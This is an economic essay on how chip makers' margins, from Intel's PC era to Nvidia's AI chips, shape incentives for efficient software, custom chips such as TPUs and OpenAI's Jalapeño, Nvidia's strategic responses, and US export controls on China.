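IBM chose an Intel processor for its first PC in 1981, and other manufacturers copied the design. Programs written for that processor's family, x86, ran on later x86 chips but not on unrelated ones, which left AMD as Intel's only large rival. Intel's share of PC processors was around 80% for much of the 2000s. *Wintel Under the Antitrust Microscope* (Hawker, 2009) compares this dominance to Microsoft's in PC operating systems. In 2009 the European Union fined Intel $1.45 billion for abusing its position. An EU court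 annulled the fine in 2022, and the European Commission imposed a smaller one in 2023.

From the mid-1990s to the late 2010s, Intel's gross margin was mostly between 50% and 65%. At 60%, a processor sells for two and a half times its direct production cost, compared with four times for Nvidia's products. The processor was also only part of the price of a PC. If a $1,000 PC contained a $200 processor, Intel's gross profit at that margin was $120, or 12% of what the buyer paid. Nvidia's gross profit is about a third of the cost of a chip-hour, so its margin might affect programmers even if Intel's did not.

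### Wirth's complaint

The best-known complaint about wasteful software is *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) by Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal. Wirth recalled that a text editor of about 1970 could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory. Program editors of 1995 needed a hundred times as much, though they still mainly inserted, deleted and moved text. He repeated a colleague's rule that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Programmers now call this Wirth's law, although Wirth thought such rules could be neither proved nor refuted.

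Wirth gave several reasons for the growth. Customers judged a program by its number of features, so software companies added more with every release. The first product on the market usually beat a better one that arrived later, so engineers had no time to simplify their designs. Faster hardware made the resulting programs tolerable.

To prove that software could be smaller, Wirth and a colleague, Jürg Gutknecht, wrote an operating system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989. Its core, including a text editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But the basic system had no icons or pictures, which many PC buyers wanted.

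In *Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008), Microsoft researcher James Larus tried to work out where the extra processing power had gone. He found that from the mid-1990s the number of lines of code in Windows grew much more slowly than processor speed, while the processor and memory that Microsoft recommended for Windows grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Windows therefore used more processing power and memory per line of code.

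Some of that power went into visible features, such as colour screens and a word processor that checked spelling as users typed. Some went into languages that made programming easier. When Larus wrote the same trivial program in C and in C#, a newer language that manages memory automatically, the C# version used about five times as much memory. Some went into security. In one research operating system, checks that prevent common memory errors added about 4.5% to running time. Part of what Wirth called fat was therefore a sensible trade of cheap computing for expensive programmers' time, much like the one mainframe owners faced around 1970. Larus could not say how large a part, because nobody had measured these effects systematically.

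### Years of progress against a fixed margin

Wirth noted that Intel's processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, while their price roughly tripled. A dollar therefore bought about 112 times as much processing power in 1993 as in 1978, an increase of about 37% a year.

The table compares this progress with the effect of a lower margin, assuming a processor costs Intel $80 to make and sells for $200.

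| Intel's gross margin | Price of the processor | Months of ordinary progress that would give the same saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $200 | – |
| 50% | $160 | 9 |
| 40% | $133 | 15 |
| 0% | $80 | 35 |

Even if Intel had sold its processors at production cost, buyers would have gained only what they got anyway by waiting three years. (The comparison assumes that Intel would have developed new processors just as quickly with less profit, which is doubtful.)

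A steady margin also did not slow the yearly improvement in processor performance. According to Larus, performance rose by 40% to 50% a year for three decades. A program that ran at half its possible speed would make up the difference on new PCs about two years later, without any work by its author. Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has told students that until about 2004 there was little point in working hard on performance.

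Around that year, processors became too hot for manufacturers to keep raising their clock speed. Intel and AMD began to put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. A program written for a single core gained little from the others, and single-core speed was expected to improve by only 10% to 15% a year even in optimistic forecasts. Because Intel's margin stayed in its usual range, the slowdown is a rough test of whether rapid progress had made programmers careless.

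Larus expected programmers to respond to slower hardware progress by tuning their code and removing old features. Some did, but in a 2020 article for IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson and two colleagues were still urging most companies to start. They named Google and Amazon as exceptions. The hardware slowdown evidently wasn't enough to change most programmers' habits within 16 years. One reason may be that ordinary PCs were already fast enough for most tasks, and Larus pointed out that they often spent their time waiting for memory or disks.

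### Who gained from leaner software

The software companies' own finances explain more. Suppose a company sells a photo editor to a million people and could spend $2 million rewriting it so that each of them could manage with a processor that costs $5 less. The rewrite would save users $5 million in total, but the company would get none of that unless it could charge more or sell more copies, and most users wouldn't notice the difference. Users also run other programs, and the most demanding one determines which processor they need. If Intel raised its prices by 20%, the saving would grow to $6 million, but the company would still have little reason to do the work.

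Microsoft had a stronger incentive, because almost every PC ran Windows and its requirements determined the cheapest PC that people could use. Larus writes that Microsoft's developers wanted high minimum requirements, which made their work easier, while its marketing staff wanted low ones so that more people could buy Windows. The requirements rose about as fast as the hardware improved, though Larus thought this balance needed more study.

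Even Microsoft would have had to share the benefit of leaner software with Intel. A textbook model of two monopolists, each selling one half of a product, shows why. Suppose buyers would pay at most $400 for a processor and Windows together, sales rise steadily as the combined price falls, and an extra unit of either costs nothing to make. If each company sets its own price, each charges about $133. Now suppose Microsoft makes Windows need $30 less memory. Buyers would then pay up to $430 for the processor and Windows, and each company's best price rises by $10. Intel gains as much as Microsoft does, even though Microsoft did all the work.

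In the same model, a single owner of both products would charge $200 for the pair instead of $267 and earn more than the two companies combined. Each company would therefore like the other to charge less. *Wintel* (Casadesus-Masanell and Yoffie, 2007) models the relationship in more detail and finds conflicts over prices, the timing of new products and who captured the most value in each product generation. Microsoft could also sell new software to people who already owned a PC, which gave it a reason to keep old machines useful, whereas Intel earned money only when someone bought a new processor.

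Intel benefited from software that needed faster chips. Nathan Myhrvold, a senior Microsoft executive, joked in the 1990s that software is a gas that expands until the hardware limits it, and added that this is why people buy new hardware. Intel also spent money to create demand. The management scholars Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson described in 2007 how Intel encouraged other companies to make products that would increase sales of its processors. Intel helped develop standard connections such as USB, let others use them royalty-free, and invested in young companies whose products needed computing power.

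A high margin makes such spending more attractive. At a 60% margin, each extra $200 processor brings in $120 that can go toward promotion, compared with $40 at a 20% margin. This effect is the opposite of induced innovation, because the margin gives the supplier a reason to find new uses for the expensive input.

### The efficiency that programmers left unused

In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues measured how far a simple program can fall short of what a computer can do. They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on a computer with 18 Intel cores. They started with a few lines of Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, then improved the program step by step.

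| Version of the program | Running time | Speed relative to plain Python |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 7.1 hours | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11 |
| C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| C on all the cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
| Work divided into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 |
| Compiler uses instructions that process several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 |
| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 |

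All seven versions do the same multiplications and additions, about 137 billion operations, so the gain comes from better use of the chip and not from a more efficient algorithm. The last version already reached about 40% of the computer's theoretical peak, so further tuning could not have made it three times faster.

Matrix multiplication is an extreme case. It consists of billions of identical, independent steps, which suit a modern processor well, while a word processor spends most of its time waiting for input. Few people who needed fast matrix multiplication would have used the slow version. Intel distributes a library of tuned mathematical routines that is about as fast as the hand-tuned program, and a Python programmer can call it with one line of code. Nvidia provides similar libraries for its GPUs. AI developers get much of this efficiency from the chip supplier, which wants its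 products to look fast.

More of the waste in ordinary software probably comes from reusing general-purpose code. In IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises only "yes" and "no", built by adapting one that recognises thousands of words. If each shortcut like this makes a program 80% as efficient as custom code, a program with 20 layers of them runs at about 1% of the possible speed (0.8²⁰). Each programmer sees only the 20% loss from their own shortcut, which saves perhaps weeks of work.

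### Fast algorithms on cheap computers

While everyday programs grew slower, researchers found much faster algorithms for some difficult problems. One example is linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to assign crews to an airline's flights. Slashdot's *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law* relays a 2010 report by advisers to the US president, which said that over 15 years faster hardware had sped up such calculations about 1,000-fold and better algorithms about 43,000-fold. Together, these gains would cut a calculation from 82 years to about a minute.

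The 43,000-fold gain comes from a single planning problem. Robert Bixby, who created the linear-programming software CPLEX, tested many problems and estimated that algorithms improved about 3,300-fold and machines about 1,600-fold between 1988 and 2004. Even by these lower estimates, algorithms contributed more than hardware while computing was rapidly getting cheaper.

The market for this software probably explains much of the difference from word processors. An airline buys a linear-programming package largely for its speed and can time two products on its own schedules before choosing one, so a faster algorithm wins customers whatever Intel charges for a processor. Many users also had problems too large for any computer they could buy, and could not just wait a year or two for better hardware.

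Linear programming was also unusually successful. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, where each family consists of the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how the number of steps each family needs in the worst case fell over time. About half the families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved more than tenfold a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced methods whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

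Better algorithms help more on larger problems. To sort n items, a simple method takes about n² steps and a good one takes about n × log₂ n. The good method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied, 18% improved faster than hardware on problems with a thousand items, 30% on problems with a million and 43% on problems with a billion. The typical family improved by 6% a year for a thousand items and 28% a year for a billion.

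Cheap hardware can therefore make algorithm research more valuable. When computing costs less, people attempt larger problems, on which a better algorithm saves a greater proportion of the work. This adds to Acemoglu's market-size effect, which comes from the growing number of users.

The timing of the discoveries offers some support for the opposite view. Sherry and Thompson found that progress peaked in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known, and slowed in later decades as computing became cheaper. Expensive machines may have encouraged people to look for better algorithms. But the field was young, and by the end of the decade some algorithms were already as fast as theoretically possible. Researchers may also have moved on to approximate methods, which the study leaves out. And many of the discoverers were academics who neither paid for their computers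 nor earned money from faster programs, so prices would have influenced them only indirectly.

Worst-case step counts are also an imperfect guide to practical performance. Some well-known matrix multiplication algorithms need so much extra work on matrices of realistic size that nobody uses them. In *Paper notes*, Mytton questions how many published algorithms ordinary programmers use. Worst-case counts can also understate progress, since much of Bixby's 3,300-fold gain came from practical improvements that they would not capture.

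### When one company pays for the servers

With websites, the same company paid both to write the software and to run it. Larus noted in 2008 that when a program runs on a provider's servers, the provider gets the whole benefit of faster chips, because it needs fewer computers for the same work. Faster code benefits the provider in the same way.

Facebook's engineers, for example, wrote the site in PHP, a language that made it easy to add features but ran slowly. As the site grew, a small team built HipHop, a program that translated PHP into C++, which runs much faster. In February 2010 Facebook announced that HipHop had reduced processor use on its web servers by about half on average. The other engineers could keep writing PHP, so the company used less computing without taking up much of their time.

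A hypothetical example shows why this was worth doing and how little Intel's margin mattered. Suppose a company runs 10,000 web servers at $3,000 a year each, and a new compiler halves the number it needs. The company saves $15 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of engineers. If processors make up a fifth of a server's cost and Intel's margin falls from 60% to 40%, processor prices fall by a third. Each server then costs about 7% less, and the compiler still saves $14 million a year.

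Facebook bought its processors from the same two companies as PC makers did. It worked on efficiency because it paid for all the servers that ran its code and had so many that one improvement could save millions of dollars. Both reasons also apply to Google and Amazon, which Leiserson and colleagues named as exceptions.

Like Facebook, frontier AI developers write the software and pay for the chips that run it, but their bills are much larger. Compute is one of their largest costs. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, so a 1% saving would be worth about $500 million a year. The history of PC software is therefore poor evidence that AI developers would ignore expensive chips, but the history of large websites suggests that they would work on efficiency even if chip margins were much lower.

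Waiting for better hardware is also a worse option for AI developers than it was for PC programmers. Performance per dollar has recently improved faster for AI chips than it did for Intel's processors, but the rent for existing AI chips rose in 2026. A developer that needed more capacity that year could not count on cheaper computing to make up for slow code.

Wirth's point about time pressure does apply to AI. A laboratory racing to release a model first may put off large savings even though it pays for the extra compute itself, as Olson suggested. Some AI developers also resemble the old PC software companies, because they publish models for others to download and the people who run those models pay for the inference. These developers have a direct reason to economise on training, but they benefit from cheaper inference only if it attracts more users or if they also run the models themselves.

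## Rival chips, in-house chips and the supplier's counter-moves

Nvidia's largest customers have responded to its prices most visibly by designing their own chips, which can save money without reducing the compute their models need. Nvidia also works on efficiency, but mostly on kinds that make its hardware more attractive.

### Changing the chip or changing the method

A high chip margin makes every way of avoiding it more attractive, including switching to other chips and using less compute. A developer may have to choose between these, because the engineers who can make a model run well on an unfamiliar chip are often the same people who could reduce the compute it needs.

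Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia chips. Switching to another supplier's chips would cut the bill by 30%, and a new method would cut the chip-hours the developer needs by 20%. On its own, the method would save $2 billion a year. If the developer switches chips first, the bill falls to $7 billion and the method saves only $1.4 billion. If the method costs $1.5 billion a year to develop and maintain, the switch makes it no longer worth adopting.

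The conflict is weaker during a shortage. A developer that can sell everything its chips produce gains from a better method on any chip.

### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips

The table shows how the main chips compared in the last quarter of 2025, the most recent period for which Epoch AI has complete sales estimates. A GB200 or GB300 is a Blackwell GPU in a system that also contains an Nvidia central processor. Multiplying each chip's share of spending by its performance per dollar gives its share of the performance sold.

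| Chip | Price per chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending | Share of performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $26,000 | 1.00 | 1% | Under 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–$42,000 | 1.76 | 26% | 20% |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–$49,000 | 2.33 | 53% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 | 4.38 | 2% | 4% |
| Google TPU v6e | About $4,100 | 5.88 | 3% | 7% |
| All others | – | 2.42 | 15% | 16% |

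Nvidia's chips accounted for 80% of the spending and 73% of the performance. The last row includes Google's other TPUs and AMD's chips. Google has since gained ground, doubling its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

A dollar spent on a TPU v6e bought 3.3 times as much rated performance as a dollar spent on a GB200. Most of that gap comes from margins rather than better engineering, since the v6e delivers only about a third more performance than the GB200 per dollar of production cost. Epoch AI estimates that a v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, compared with about $6,400 for Nvidia's B200. The v6e is also an inference chip, with less memory than Google's training chips.

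Google still pays a chip supplier's margin. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC, probably earns a gross margin of around 60% on TPUs, which means it charges about 2.5 times its cost. The newer TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. Amazon pays its partners less because it owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs. Amazon had put more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips into service by early 2026, and Anthropic is their main user.

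The prices in the table leave out whatever margin Google and Amazon add when they rent out or sell their chips, so the saving for an outside customer such as Anthropic is smaller than the table suggests.

AMD sells its chips to anyone, as Nvidia does, and its overall gross margin has been a little above 50%. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many chips OpenAI deploys. The share deal is effectively a large discount for a customer willing to do the work of switching.

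Like Nvidia's chips, all of these need TSMC's factories and scarce memory. As long as those limit supply, a developer that switches chips mostly changes who earns the profit on a given amount of compute.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It developed the chip with Broadcom and intends it only for inference. OpenAI says the project went from design to production in nine months with help from its own AI models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the team to sending the finished design to the factory, a pace they still call extremely fast.

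In OpenAI's tests on three open models, its Jalapeño chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. OpenAI based this comparison on each chip's rated power, and the gap was narrower when it counted all the power a data centre uses per chip.

Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already reaching customers when Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. They put Vera Rubin's output per megawatt at 5.4 times that of the Blackwell-based GB200. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't show whether Vera Rubin or Jalapeño is better, but it does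 suggest that Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell is a poor guide to how it compares with what Nvidia sells now.

Jalapeño is also still a small project. People familiar with the talks describe a plan to install some 300 megawatts of the chips in a leased data centre (The Information, *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*). That is about 1% of the AI computing that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026. OpenAI is keeping the chip for its own use for now (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*).

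### Switching costs and coding agents

CUDA is the best-known obstacle to leaving Nvidia, but most researchers rarely write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which can translate it for several kinds of chip, though making the translated model run fast is harder.

Speed depends on the kernels that do the arithmetic. A good kernel divides each calculation into blocks that just fit in the chip's fastest memory, and fetches the next block while the chip works on the current one. On a chip with a different amount of fast memory, the same block size can leave the arithmetic units idle, so engineers have to retune important kernels for each chip.

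They also have to divide the model differently. A large model runs across many chips that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 GPUs closely, while Jalapeño connects 128 chips in a rack through Ethernet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. A division of work that suits one of these networks may overload the other.

*The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarises an essay in which Jeffrey Emanuel argued that language models were becoming good enough to help move software to other chips. He also thought Nvidia's margins gave its biggest customers a huge incentive to try.

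AI coding agents have since become much better at this kind of work. OpenAI's staff moved the video game *Doom* to the Jalapeño chip using only instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent. They did this as a joke, and a 1993 game doesn't test a chip's speed. The kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote for OpenAI are better evidence, although improving code on a familiar chip is easier than starting on a new one.

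Agents have probably not removed every obstacle to switching chips. Shan and colleagues point out that a real service also depends on routers that assign requests to chips and on caches that store earlier work for reuse. They had seen no Jalapeño results on their preferred test, which exercises these parts. Companies must also trust a new chip enough to commit billions of dollars to it, and that trust takes time to build however quickly agents write code.

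Agents may help more with switching chips than with developing better algorithms, though they make both cheaper. An agent can check a new kernel within minutes by comparing its output and speed with the old one's. Checking a new training method takes far longer because someone has to train models with it.

### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which methods look efficient. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Ideas that don't suit the hardware run slowly, so researchers test them less and may conclude that they don't work.

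Pruning is an example. Many of a trained model's parameters contribute little, so researchers can often set most of them to zero with only a small loss of accuracy. If 90% are zero, the model needs only a tenth of the multiplications. But a GPU gets its speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. When the zeros are scattered, the chip either multiplies them anyway or spends time finding the nonzero numbers. A pruned model can therefore take as long to run as the original.

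In 2020 Nvidia released the A100, a chip that could skip zeros in a model's parameters if two in every group of four were zero. Researchers could then speed up models by pruning, but only if they removed parameters in this pattern, and the largest possible speedup was twofold instead of tenfold.

A different way of skipping work, the mixture-of-experts model, has since become far more common. It contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The design succeeded partly because it suited existing chips, since each expert is a solid block of numbers that a GPU multiplies efficiently. All three open models in OpenAI's Jalapeño tests use it.

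Developers pay for chip-hours, not operations. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as the old one but uses only 15% of a chip's capacity instead of 45%. It then needs one and a half times as many chip-hours (0.5 × 45 ÷ 15), so a developer will reject it however expensive chips are. High chip prices therefore encourage methods that run efficiently on the chips developers already use, which for most of them are Nvidia's. Relying on those methods can make it harder to switch to another supplier.

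There are more kinds of AI chip now than when Hooker wrote, and coding agents can write kernels for unusual methods, which engineers would not have had time to write. But TPUs, Trainium and Jalapeño are all built to multiply large blocks of numbers, because that operation makes up nearly all of the computation in today's models. OpenAI also designed Jalapeño's network around the traffic produced when a model is divided across chips in existing ways. A method that needs very different hardware would probably run poorly on all of these chips.

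### How a dominant seller responds to substitutes

Economists studied a similar contest after the oil crises. Two 1983 papers, *Strategic Considerations in Invention and Innovation* by Dasgupta, Gilbert and Stiglitz and *Strategic Timing and Pricing of a Substitute in a Cartelized Resource Market* by Gallini, Lewis and Ware, modelled a powerful seller of a resource such as oil and a buyer who can develop a substitute. The seller sets its prices according to when it expects the substitute to arrive, and the buyer considers how developing one will change those prices.

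Suppose designing an in-house chip costs $3 billion, and each chip then costs $12,000 to buy and does the work of one Nvidia chip.

1. A buyer that needs 200,000 chips must spread the design cost over all of them, which adds $15,000 to each. It will design its own chip only if Nvidia charges more than $27,000.
2. A buyer that needs a million chips adds only $3,000 to each, so it will design its own if Nvidia charges more than $15,000.
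3. Once a buyer has a working design, the $3 billion is gone whatever it does next. Nvidia must now charge less than $12,000 to win the buyer back.

This helps explain why the companies that design their own chips are very large, and why Nvidia has the most reason to offer them discounts. A buyer can also benefit from a substitute without using it much. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia systems because it might buy TPUs instead, before it had deployed any.

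The effect of a later price cut on the incentive to invest depends on who gets the cut. If Nvidia lowers its price only for the buyer that designed a chip, that buyer gets the discount it wanted. If Nvidia lowers its price for everyone, the buyer's competitors get the same discount without spending $3 billion, so each of them would prefer that another company did the work. A startup that designs a chip to sell is even worse off, because it can't recover its costs at a price of $12,000.

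Research into better algorithms carries the same risk. In the example at the start of this section, the developer's new method would save $2 billion a year at Nvidia's old price. If Nvidia cut its price by 30% after the developer had paid for the research, the method would save $1.4 billion, less than the research cost. A developer that expects such a cut may never start the research. But if Nvidia would cut its price only because customers had become more efficient, the lower price is part of what they gain from the research.

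An important difference between chips and oil is that Nvidia cannot save this year's factory capacity for next year. An oil producer that sells less today can sell the oil later, so it has to decide when to use up its stock.

### Second-sourcing as a promise

Customers who invest in a supplier's product face the opposite danger, that its price will rise. In Farrell and Gallini's model (*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, 1988), customers must pay a set-up cost, such as the cost of writing software, before they can use a monopolist's product. Once they have paid, the monopolist can charge more. Customers who foresee this may refuse to adopt the product, and the monopolist can't credibly promise to keep prices low.

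The monopolist can solve this by letting another company make the same product. Competition will hold the price down later, so customers are willing to invest now. The monopolist makes less profit on each sale but sells more.

Intel did something like this in the early 1980s, when it licensed its PC processors to AMD and other manufacturers. IBM wanted more than one supplier before it would depend on the chip. By 1985 so much software ran on Intel's design that customers no longer needed the reassurance of a second supplier, and Intel did not license the next processor, the 386, to other manufacturers.

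Nvidia has no second source for its GPUs and has not needed one to attract customers. Developers that fear dependence on Nvidia have created their own alternatives by designing chips or placing large orders with Google and AMD. The lack of a second source may also discourage efficiency research that tunes software for Nvidia's chips. If a developer spends $500 million on such tuning, Nvidia can take part of the gain by charging more for its next generation of chips. Nvidia would find it harder to take the gain from an algorithm that works equally well on a TPU.

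### When efficiency helps the chip seller

Nvidia can gain or lose when its customers need less compute. During a shortage it sells every chip anyway, so the effect depends on how much each chip can earn for its owner.

Suppose a new method doubles the number of tokens every chip can produce, and the number of chips is fixed. The price of a token must fall until customers want twice as many. With a demand elasticity of 2, the price falls by 29%, so each chip earns 41% more and Nvidia can eventually charge more for it. With an elasticity of 1, each chip earns the same as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the token price falls by three-quarters and each chip earns half as much. (In general, earnings per chip change by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/ε), where ε is the elasticity.)

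Nvidia can gain more safely from efficiency improvements that work only on its own chips than from ones that also work on rivals' chips. Suppose a rival's $10,000 chip produces 100 tokens a second and Nvidia's produces 200. Ignoring electricity and other costs, a customer will pay up to $20,000 for Nvidia's. If Nvidia gives away software that raises its chip's output to 250, the customer will pay up to $25,000. If a new algorithm instead raises both chips' output by a quarter, Nvidia's chip still produces twice as much as the rival's, so the most Nvidia can charge remains $20,000.

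Nvidia has a strong reason to improve how well models run on its chips, but it benefits from general algorithmic progress only if cheaper AI attracts enough new use.

### Nvidia's efficiency work

Much of what Nvidia does fits this reasoning. Its free software Dynamo divides the work of answering a request among GPUs and sends each request to a machine that already holds the relevant data. This raises the output of a data centre full of Nvidia hardware but does little for other companies' chips.

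Nvidia's number formats can also add work for developers who switch to a rival's chip. Recent Nvidia chips support NVFP4, a format that uses only four bits per number. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the chip divides the numbers into groups of 16 and stores a shared multiplier for each group. MXFP4, an open standard that Jalapeño supports, uses groups of 32 and a coarser multiplier. NVFP4 is usually more accurate, but a model prepared for it needs conversion before it can run at full speed on a rival's chip.

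Nvidia also publishes research that other developers can use. In 2025 it published a method for training in NVFP4, its 4-bit number format, and tested it on a model with 12 billion parameters. The same year it released Nemotron Nano 2, an open model. Attention layers compare every token with all earlier ones, and Nemotron Nano 2 replaces most of them with layers that need less computation on long texts. Nvidia reported up to six times the output of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of similar size. Much of that gain comes from the model's design, which developers can also use on other chips.

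Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Free models make sense for a company that expects cheaper AI to increase demand for chips. They also help thousands of smaller companies run AI without renting it from OpenAI or Google. Those companies are attractive customers for Nvidia because none is large enough to design its own chip.

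Nvidia's yearly chip releases also make it harder for customers to leave. Between 2017 and 2024 it introduced a new generation every two or three years, but it now releases a new or upgraded chip every year. The GB300 reached customers two quarters after the GB200 and offered about 32% more performance per dollar. For a company halfway through designing its own chip, this is much like Nvidia cutting its prices after the company has already invested. OpenAI began work on its Jalapeño chip in 2024, when Nvidia's leading chip was Blackwell, but Jalapeño must now compete with Vera Rubin.

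Frequent releases also shorten the useful life of tuned kernels, which makes tuning less rewarding, but an algorithm that works on any chip keeps its value. It is hard to say how much of the release pace is strategy, because a company facing strong rivals would also want to improve its products as fast as it could. Nvidia's gross margin rose slightly over the year to October 2026, so it has evidently not needed general price cuts to keep its customers.

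### Licences and acquisitions

Nvidia also buys technology that could save its customers compute. Olson's column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, treats the $6 billion licence from Poolside as a response to the threat from efficient models. The terms only weakly support this interpretation. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Nvidia licensed the software Poolside used to build its models, offered jobs to 109 of its staff and invested $1 billion in the remaining company.

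The licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can still offer the software to others. If Nvidia had wanted to keep efficient methods away from its customers, it would have bought exclusive rights. It more likely wants the software and the staff to improve its own chips and models. Hiring 109 people could still weaken Poolside as an independent source of such methods.

Nvidia made similar deals with the inference-chip designer Groq, for $20 billion, and the networking startup Enfabrica, for about $900 million. Groq was a possible substitute for Nvidia's GPUs. It continues to operate, but investors valued what remained at only $3.5 billion in August 2026. As in second-sourcing, two companies can use the same technology, but here the dominant company is acquiring a rival's design instead of sharing its own.

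Run:ai fits Olson's theory more closely. Its software lets several jobs share GPUs that would otherwise stand idle, so a customer can do the same work with fewer chips. Nvidia bought the company in 2024 but released the central part of its software as open source the following year, so the purchase is weak evidence that Nvidia was trying to suppress efficiency.

Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face could matter more for switching costs. More than 18 million people use the platform to share models, so developers' chip purchases are influenced by which chips run those models well by default. Huang promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting rival chips and that users won't need Nvidia's hardware. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reported on December 4, 2026, that the deal was still on schedule.

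The US Justice Department has been examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over how AI models reach their users and let it harm rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Even if Nvidia kept every promise Huang made, it could still give its own chips the best-tested software first.

Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to a Reuters report cited by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The inquiry is not evidence that Nvidia did so. But during a shortage, such an offer could influence customers more than a discount, and those with Nvidia's networking equipment would find it harder to add another company's chips.

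### Investment in customers

Nvidia also finances some of the companies that buy its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of financing for OpenAI's data centres about a week before OpenAI presented its Jalapeño results in August 2026. Such help can keep a customer from leaving without Nvidia having to cut its list price for everyone else.

The effect on efficiency depends on how Nvidia structures the help. Under a plan announced in September 2025, Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, and Huang estimated that each gigawatt includes about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. If OpenAI could not have raised the money as cheaply elsewhere, part of the investment would have worked like a discount on every chip, and OpenAI would have gained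 less from using fewer chips. The discount would have been smaller than the 29% these figures imply, because Nvidia would have received shares in return.

An investment that doesn't depend on chip purchases leaves the price of each extra chip unchanged. OpenAI would still save just as much by using one fewer chip, though with more cash it might feel less pressure to look for savings.

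## Chinese developers under chip export controls

Chinese developers have built models that trail the American frontier by months while using a small fraction of the compute. American export controls have given these developers a strong reason to save compute since October 2022, so their experience is the closest natural experiment for the argument about chip margins. But the controls limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese companies can get, whereas a margin raises the price of chips that anyone can buy.

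Even if export controls pushed Chinese developers strongly toward less compute-intensive methods, that would not prove that high margins have the same effect. A limit on chips leaves a developer with money it can spend on engineers, while a high price leaves it with less. A developer that can get only a deliberately weakened chip also has a reason to work around that particular weakness, which a high price would not give it. The controls were also a far bigger shock than Nvidia's price rise for 2027, so if Chinese developers barely responded to them, a higher margin would probably have little effect.

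### The controls from 2022 to 2026

- **October 2022.** The US Commerce Department issued its first controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them a year later. Nvidia could no longer sell the A100 or H100 there, so it offered the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900).
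- **October 2023.** The revised rule also covered the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but much less arithmetic power.
- **December 2024.** The department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's AI chips needed from South Korea. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to build up a stockpile.
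- **2025.** The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July. Later in the year President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip from the same generation as the H100.
- **January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual refusal of H200 exports with a case-by-case review. It limited shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers.
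- **November 2026.** The department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

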